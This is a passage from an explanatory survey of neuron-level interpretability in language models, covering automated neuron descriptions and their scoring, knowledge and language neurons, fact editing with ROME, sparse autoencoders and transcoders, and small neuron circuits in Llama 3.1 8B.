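If substituting the mean changes the model's token probabilities by 0.010 on some measure and substituting the predictions changes them by only 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also found that people preferred explanations with higher scores.

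OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that most of the explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. At that correlation, predictions based on the explanations account for only about 2 percent of the variance in a neuron's activation. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that about 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, scored above 0.7. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of these as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger models.

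The low scores could mean that GPT-4 is bad at describing neurons or that many neurons have no short description, and there is evidence for both. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, so the scores were low partly because of GPT-4's explanations. But when Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the directions were bound to score higher than the unadjusted neurons. Still, the size of the gap suggests that features in this layer often don't align with single neurons.

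Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved the procedure and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron's positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, and a second model selected the description from each set that best predicted the activations. Generating several descriptions helps because their quality varies so much. For one neuron, a description about "technical or context-specific words" scored 0.04, while one about "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

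On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for descriptions by one of the researchers, who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The model that predicted the activations had been trained on automated descriptions, which may have favoured them. With a model that had no such training, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so their size depends heavily on which model makes the predictions. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much descriptions improved, especially since the neurons and the text also differed.

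*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions, because a single one may blur unrelated meanings together. Language models split a broad description into separate conditions and group the similar ones. They then rewrite each group's description up to five times, guided by its score. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, this refinement raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508, with about five descriptions per neuron. The gains in other layers and models were mostly similar or somewhat larger. Part of the gain is expected, because the refinement keeps the descriptions that score highest on the reported measure.

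Several descriptions of a neuron can all refer to one concept. An earlier method described neuron 12085 as responding to the names of American cities such as Corvallis and Rolla, often in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea, so they are poor evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

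### What a high score can hide

The text that activates a neuron most depends on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran several collections of text through BERT, an early transformer. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme within one collection, but could share a different theme in another. The same thing happened with directions in BERT's activation space. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a complicated neuron can seem to represent one simple concept to a researcher who uses only one collection.

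Scoring a description on new text from the same collection does not solve this. It can also miss that a description is too broad, as EleutherAI, a research group, points out. Its example is a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text consists of 20 passages that strongly activate this unit and five random ones, as in Choi and colleagues' method. Every "stop" in the 20 passages will follow "don't" or "won't", and the random passages may not contain the word at all. If they don't, the description "the word 'stop'" predicts the activations perfectly. But if only one in ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text follows "don't" or "won't", the correlation between predicted and actual activations there would be just 0.32.

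Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, proposed a stricter test. If a description is right, the neuron should activate on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. One can therefore measure the description's precision (the share of matching text that activates the neuron) and recall (the share of activating text that matches). In the "stop" example, recall would be 100 percent but precision only 10 percent. They also treated each description as a causal claim. If the model uses a neuron to represent a concept, changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with that concept.

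Huang and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The errors are direct evidence against the explanations. The weak causal effects are harder to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information. Still, they show that a good description of what activates a neuron is not enough to predict the effect of changing it. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language may be a better medium for explanations than English, because its meaning is exact.

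The scores also need testing. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took labels marking where a concept is present and either removed many correct ones or added many false ones. A useful score should fall in both cases, but many common scores hardly changed. For example, if a score measures only how many of a neuron's strongest activations a concept covers, a concept that covers everything gets a perfect score. Correlation was among the better measures, but as the "stop" example shows, it works only if the test text includes cases where the description is wrong.

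Researchers can also test a description by generating new examples from it. Ji and colleagues did this with pictures for the neurons of image classifiers. For text, Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues in which a language model writes passages that fit a description. The score is how many standard deviations higher the unit's activation is on these passages than on unrelated text. In tests on artificial units with known descriptions, the method recovered 88 percent of the descriptions, and about 67 percent when the researchers added noise or restricted the set of texts. Generated examples can expose a description that is wrong or too broad, but not one that is too narrow, because a neuron for all sports would pass a test for "tennis".

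### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons responsible for single facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability P of the correct answer:

Attr_i = a_i ∫₀¹ P′(α · a_i) dα

Here a_i is the neuron's normal activation, and P′(α · a_i) is how fast P rises with the neuron's activation at α · a_i. The formula adds up the neuron's influence as its activation increases from zero to normal. If nothing else changes along the way, the result is P(a_i) − P(0), which is how much P would fall if someone set the neuron to zero.

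A neuron might score highly because it responds to the wording of a sentence rather than to the fact. To exclude such neurons, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most phrasings, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, leaving most of it intact, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The same changes to neurons chosen by a simpler method had little effect. These results confirm that the neurons influence the answer, which is roughly what the method had selected them for.

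To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the neurons' output weights. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each v_i and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The model's answer changed in 48.5 percent of attempts and became the intended answer in 34.4 percent. Editing random neurons changed the answer in 4.7 percent of attempts and never produced the intended one. The 34.4 percent success rate is about half the rate Anthony Bau and colleagues achieved when they changed past tense to present with a single neuron. But the tasks are very different, because there are only a few tenses to choose from, whereas a fact could have thousands of possible answers.

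### Editing a layer instead of neurons

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a whole layer's output weights. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2019 papers about concept neurons, David Bau on image generators and Belinkov on translation.

Causal tracing is a way to find the layers that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. It runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" three times. The first run is normal, and the model answers "Seattle". The second run adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run, to measure how much of the lost probability returns. Over about 1,000 facts, restoring a middle-layer vector at the subject's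 last token had a large effect. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

ROME then edits the output weights of one of these MLP layers, using the same rank-one formula as the edits to image generators described earlier. The formula gives the layer a new output for one pattern of activations and changes its other outputs as little as possible. Here the pattern is the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the researchers use optimization to find an output that makes the model give the new answer. The edit can change the output weights of every neuron in the layer, some much more than others.

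Meng and colleagues compared the methods on false facts, such as a new city for a well-known landmark. The first two columns of the table give the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the share in which it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

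| Method, applied to GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Editing knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL barely improved on making no edit. Dai and colleagues had developed the method on BERT, so it may not have suited GPT-2 XL, but the result supports the view that a few neurons give too little control over a fact. Similarly, a single direction worked better than 60 neurons for watermarks in generated images of churches.

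### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many layers of GPT-J, a larger language model, and found almost no relationship between how well edits worked in a layer and how large an effect causal tracing found there. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the tracing results added almost nothing to a prediction of success based on the layer's number alone. This is evidence against the idea that ROME works because the fact was stored in the layer it edits, since facts should then be easiest to edit where tracing finds the largest effect.

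Suppose, for example, that for "The Eiffel Tower is in", layer 5 adds 4 points to the score for "Paris", and the rest of the model adds 1 point each to "Paris" and "Rome". The model answers "Paris", by 5 points to 1. A researcher then edits layer 15 so that it adds 6 points to "Rome" whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower. The model now answers "Rome", by 7 points to 5, although layer 15 had nothing to do with the original answer. Layer 5 still adds 4 points to "Paris", so the edit has changed the answer without changing the stored fact.

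Removing neurons has a related problem. If a neuron signals only that the next word should be a city, setting it to zero lowers the probability of "Paris", but also of "Rome" and "London" in other sentences. To argue that a neuron stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers would need to show that removing it damages this fact in every wording and leaves similar facts alone. Even then, the neuron might only identify the tower, with its location stored elsewhere.

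Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, raised two further objections. They used the same methods to find and edit neurons for grammar, such as whether a noun follows "this" or "these". The methods worked about as well as they did for facts, so success does not show that the neurons contain knowledge in particular. They also tested whether edited facts carried over to closely related statements. A model edited to give a country a new capital should name that country when asked what the city is the capital of, and should give the same answer when a word in the question is replaced by a synonym. The edits largely failed these tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store complicated patterns, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

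Their second objection is stronger against editing than against neurons. A transformer may store a fact and its reverse separately, in which case a perfect edit of one would leave the other unchanged. But someone trying to correct a model's beliefs has much the same problem whether the edit missed the right neurons or a second place also needed editing.

### Language-specific neurons

Neurons for particular languages have been a more promising target for editing, perhaps because a language affects nearly every token of a text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found them by comparing how often each neuron is active in different languages. If p_l is the share of tokens in language l on which a neuron is active, they compute

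q_l = p_l / Σ_m p_m and H = −Σ_l q_l log q_l

The entropy H is low if the neuron is active mainly in one language. For example, a neuron that is active on 40 percent of French tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of four other languages has an entropy of 0.43, compared with 1.61 for a neuron equally active in all five. Tang and colleagues selected the neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are not often active in any language.

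Most of these neurons were in the first and last layers. Switching off the neurons for one language damaged the model's ability in that language much more than in others. The researchers could also influence which language the model answered in by switching some neurons off and others on. This is better causal evidence than most automated descriptions have, but it concerns groups of neurons, not single ones. It also doesn't show what the neurons detect, because switching off neurons that respond to accented letters or common French word endings could have the same effect as switching off neurons that represent "French".

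Later work has extended this control but also found limits. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues studied 21 languages in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Adding to or multiplying the activations of language neurons steered the models better than replacing the activations. Steering worked best for languages with plenty of training text. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues tried to use such neurons to improve performance in languages with little training text, but did not succeed. Neurons that help determine which language a model writes in may have little to do with how well it reasons in that language.

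Automated descriptions also let people edit neurons without searching for them first. Choi and colleagues built an interface where users look up neurons by description and strengthen or weaken whole groups at once. This depends on the descriptions being right about when a neuron is inactive as well as when it is active. The interface returned "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, so weakening them could affect much more than religious text.

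A list of neurons to edit can also go out of date. Wilam points out that researchers usually compile lists of knowledge and language neurons from a single checkpoint. If the neurons in other models change during training as much as those in his code model did, researchers would have to find them again after every round of training.

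## Can circuits in language models be traced through single neurons?

Circuits can be traced through single neurons for some tasks. Results from 2026 show that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to make a verb agree with its subject, and that a two-step answer about state capitals can also be traced through neurons. For several years before that, most researchers who traced circuits in this much detail used features learned by a second network, because they thought neurons responded to too many unrelated things.

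### From neurons to learned features

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, no list of neurons can give every feature its own entry. A longer list of directions might. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list by rewriting a layer's activations x as the activations a of a larger set of features, then reconstructing x from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard design as follows:

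z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = max(0, z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first two lines are the encoder and the third is the decoder. Row i of W_enc is the direction that feature i responds to, column i of W_dec is the direction it adds back, and the b terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. A variant called Top-K drops the second term and keeps only the k features with the highest scores.

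Suppose an SAE for the earlier example of three features in two neurons uses the three directions, 120 degrees apart, in both its encoder and its decoder. When only A is present, only the SAE feature for A is active, and the decoder returns the neurons' values exactly. Each SAE feature has one meaning, even though both neurons are polysemantic. When A and B are both present, the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43) instead of the neurons' actual values, (0.5, 0.87), so the method works best if features rarely occur together.

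*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, tested SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer. The SAE found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the features scored much higher. This was strong evidence for SAEs in that model, but a layer of only 512 neurons may need superposition more than the 14,336-neuron layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

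### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder has a similar encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons in a circuit. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Each node is a feature active on one particular prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the model's answer. To make the contributions add up, the method holds the model's non-linear steps fixed at their values on that prompt.

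*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could have memorised "Austin" as the answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph supported the second explanation. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer along with features that favour naming a capital.

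### The costs of learned features

Researchers have to train a new SAE or transcoder for every layer they want to study, and again if the model's weights change. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so a circuit that is faithful to the model must include an error term for everything the features miss. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that nobody can interpret this term.

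The features can also mislead. In a larger SAE, one feature may split into several narrower ones, such as a city feature that splits into one for European cities and one for American cities. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for cities and another for Paris, with decoder directions of length one at right angles to each other. If the word "Paris" activates both at a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. If the Paris feature's direction instead lies halfway between those two directions, that feature alone can produce the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a city feature that is active for every city except Paris. A researcher who traced a sentence about Paris might then wrongly conclude that the model did not represent Paris as a city.

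These problems do not affect every learned dictionary equally. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report no splitting or absorption in their transcoders unless they changed the training method. Barez and colleagues list other problems with SAEs, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training begins from a different random start. Researchers have also trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and found that common summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned.

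### A neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences contain a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

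Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. For a circuit C, m(C) is this difference when every unit outside the circuit has its mean activation, m(not C) is the difference when only the circuit's units have their means, m(all) is the normal difference, and m(none) is the difference when every unit has its mean. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

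completeness = (m(not C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the model normally prefers "are" by 4 points and has no preference when all units are set to their mean values. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model alone produces 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because less of the ability lies outside the circuit. Arora and colleagues use "sparse" to mean that a small circuit can have high faithfulness and low completeness.

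Replacing neurons one at a time to see which matter would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance with a method called RelP:

RelP_v = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m*/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original sentence, v(x′) is its activation after the subject changes between singular and plural, and ∂m*/∂v is the effect of a small change in v on the verb scores. The asterisk means that this effect comes from a simplified copy of the model, which produces the same output on that sentence but treats the attention weights and some other non-linear parts as constants.

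Each neuron's value in Llama is the product of two terms, which requires a further correction. If the terms are 3 and 2, the value is 6. Multiplying each term by its effect on the product gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, so the method halves both contributions. Arora and colleagues used the copy only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts include the same neuron separately at each word, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance.

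Earlier comparisons used the values that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of these neurons inside the layer, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. Nothing makes features line up with individual coordinates of those values. Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they used them instead of the activations inside the layer. Earlier work also relied on integrated gradients, which averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between x′ and x. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the remaining gap and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

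The results also held when the researchers found the circuits without matched pairs of sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to SAE features, but the evidence that the two are equally good is clearest for Llama. The agreement test did not include transcoders, the features used in attribution graphs. It also covered only one rule of grammar. Models use that rule constantly, so they might have dedicated neurons for it, and a rarer ability could require a much larger circuit.

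### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example with neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automated descriptions, by Choi and colleagues, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups among the learned features of a different model.

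| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | No description listed |
| Say a capital | 4 | Includes the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for the step through Texas, although a multiplier as extreme as −4 may produce activations that never occur normally.

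A milder test varied the activation of one neuron from the "Say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value, on 50 questions about different cities. In most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron therefore has a consistent effect on the second step of the reasoning.

The match between the six groups is less surprising than it looks because the researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons to describe and already knew which groups to expect. They had also excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits. The changes in the model's answers show that the selected neurons matter, but the other 234 may contribute in ways that fit the researchers' explanation less well. Keeping only the 23 and replacing the others with their mean activations would show how much of the answer the six groups explain.

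### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons and learned features can produce such similar circuits, they may be partly the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the weights of features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the weights of the models' own neurons.

A neuron in these models multiplies two numbers, which measure how far the input lies along two directions, W_gate and W_up. Its activation is strongly positive only when both numbers are large and positive, so the neuron responds most to inputs along W_up + W_gate. For strongly negative activations, the corresponding direction is W_up − W_gate. Like Choi and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

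They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. The cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is a demanding test, because in a space of 2,500 dimensions even the best match among 20,000 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1.

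In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the transcoder's features for the smallest model and 37.1 percent for the largest. But they were active so often that they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations, respectively. Their share of features rises because the larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same size. In early layers, neuron features were much rarer and sometimes almost absent.

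Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many features appeared in both.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recurred | Recurring features that matched a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
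| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Even with a million features, the transcoder had only slightly more stable features than the layer has neurons (20,480, counting each sign separately). Neuron features were therefore much more reliable than the rest. But about half of the stable features in the largest transcoder matched no neuron, and the researchers leave open what many of these represent.

Another test compared how small changes in input affect the output of the original layer and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features seem to help the transcoder reproduce the layer's output without following the layer's own computation. Even 0.3 is low, so a transcoder may be a poor guide to how a layer responds to small changes.

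The overlap extends to circuits that other researchers had already studied. Feucht and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

A neuron that matches a feature may still have more than one meaning. The neuron features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so a feature may represent only the clearest part of what its neuron responds to.

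### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

These studies started with tasks that people had chosen, such as agreement and capitals. Curt Tigges, who led the earlier work on sentiment directions, and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for sparse computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues found evidence that neurons compute sparsely there too. They used small circuits to work out what neurons do, and wrote short descriptions that could predict when the neurons would be strongly active.

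Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, instead derived the groups from ten million prompts. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the model's most likely next token, and listed the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For example, if one neuron is listed for 1 percent of the prompts and another for 2 percent, they should appear together about 2,000 times by chance. Appearing together 3,000 times would be about 22 standard deviations above that. The researchers used a program to divide the resulting network of links into "communities" and kept those with at most 128 neurons.

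They tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring how far the next-token probabilities moved. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. To explain a prediction, a community had to pass three tests within the same layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7. Otherwise the layers hardly matter, and keeping any group of neurons would preserve the prediction.
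- Keeping the community while removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.

The words "nearly all" are necessary because 17 neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of the prompts always stayed active.

One community helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", removing six of this community's neurons, spread across six layers, gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had little effect. Keeping only those six and four of the always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

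The neurons in this community can replace one another. On 100 prompts, after the other neurons in the six layers were removed, also removing any one of the community's six neurons made almost no difference. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The communities explained 10.3 percent of the new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. A prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for what the MLP neurons contribute in at least one layer, while attention and the other layers work normally. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a community that accounted for twelve or more layers. The 10.3 percent therefore includes predictions that are only partly understood.

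The result may also understate how much sparse computation there is. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses neurons that work together at different positions. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail, although a neuron might take part in several computations. The results change with the choice of prompts.

The communities mostly do simple jobs. A language model sorted many of them by function and classed 42.3 percent as completing common phrases, such as "each other". Another 19.5 percent made particular tokens less likely, and only 3.7 percent retrieved information or computed something. These labels may contain errors, but they suggest that the clearest neuron groups are often simpler than the chain from Dallas to Austin.

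### Small circuits with unclear neurons

A small circuit can still be too complex for people to understand. Arora and colleagues also measured the connections between neurons in the agreement task, starting with the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent, far too many to follow by eye. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that describes such circuits automatically.

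The neurons' descriptions may also be unhelpful. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Say Austin" group is active on words ending in "un". Both could easily contribute to the answer "Austin", but someone who read only the group names would have a wrong idea of what these neurons do elsewhere.

A circuit can be small even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and cooking terms still counts as one neuron in a circuit for agreement, and sentences about parents and secretaries may never trigger its response to cooking terms. Later layers can also tell a neuron's meanings apart by combining it with other neurons, as they may do for cars and dogs in InceptionV1. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining units can pick out concepts that no single unit can. Combining units fails, for instance, when the examples of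 one concept surround those of another.

Small circuits limit how widely a model can spread its features. If agreement used 20 features, each spread over 100 neurons with little overlap, the circuit would need nearly 2,000 neurons. In a circuit of 200 neurons, each feature could have about ten. The result is evidence against features spread thinly over a whole layer, but is compatible with superposition among small groups of neurons.

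Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and on the automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL, now argues that most neurons aren't polysemantic. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also judged that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas he could interpret only 1.7 percent in 2023.

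The two percentages for GPT-2 XL measure different things. The earlier one is the share of neurons whose GPT-4 explanations predicted their activations well, while the new one is the share that seem to have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns against treating the change as a like-for-like improvement.

Cammarata's most striking example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks both contain a pointed V shape, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If he is right, *Zoom In* was wrong to rule out a shared property. But the neuron also responds to cat legs, which fit his description less obviously. Researchers could test his explanation with drawings of plain V shapes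 at different angles, as they tested the curve detectors with drawings of arcs.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about how broad a concept can be. A neuron for "pointed things" has one meaning, but knowing that meaning may not be enough to predict which pictures of cats and cars will activate it. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee understanding all of it, because the neuron could have a different role in combination with others.

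Circuits don't settle this disagreement. The model uses the Dallas neurons to reach a certain answer, whether or not they do something unrelated in other texts. But such unrelated roles matter to anyone who wants to edit or monitor the model, as with the "bible" neurons that were also active on unrelated text.

### What learned features still do better

The comparison between neurons and transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study has mixed results.

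| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing an MLP layer's output | Transcoders are better |
| Preserving the model's predictions with a replacement for the layer | Transcoders are better than unadjusted neurons, but neurons are better after training a linear correction |
| Having a consistent meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
| Having a consistent meaning at activations of all strengths | Transcoders are better |
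| Detecting concepts in a standard set of 113 classification tasks | Neurons are as good or better |
| Representing particular two-word phrases | Transcoders are much better |

For the second comparison, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. This preserved the model's predictions poorly until they trained a linear map to correct the layer's output, so the neurons' advantage depended on extra training. The best transcoders also scored higher than neurons on the attribution graphs themselves when both used 10 to 100 active units.

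The strongest evidence for learned features comes from two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted it, then checked whether the text that most activated each unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features but almost none of the neurons. The neurons could still distinguish text with the phrase from text without it very accurately.

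Learned features can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the prompt activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 but no neuron specifically for red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour. Superposition would predict this result, though it is only one example. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such features.

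SAEs can also describe the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers, which have no natural neurons. Cross-layer transcoders could make circuits shorter by representing a repeated computation once. For example, a single cross-layer feature might replace the six neurons in six layers that make up the community for "an". But the circuit diagram would be misleading if the model does not compute the feature that way. In two such transcoders, features that relied more on their connections to later layers tended to match neurons less closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that those connections don't reflect the original model's computation.

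The advantage on specific phrases may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which Elhage and colleagues had expected to need superposition less. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched 20.1 percent of the two-word phrases.
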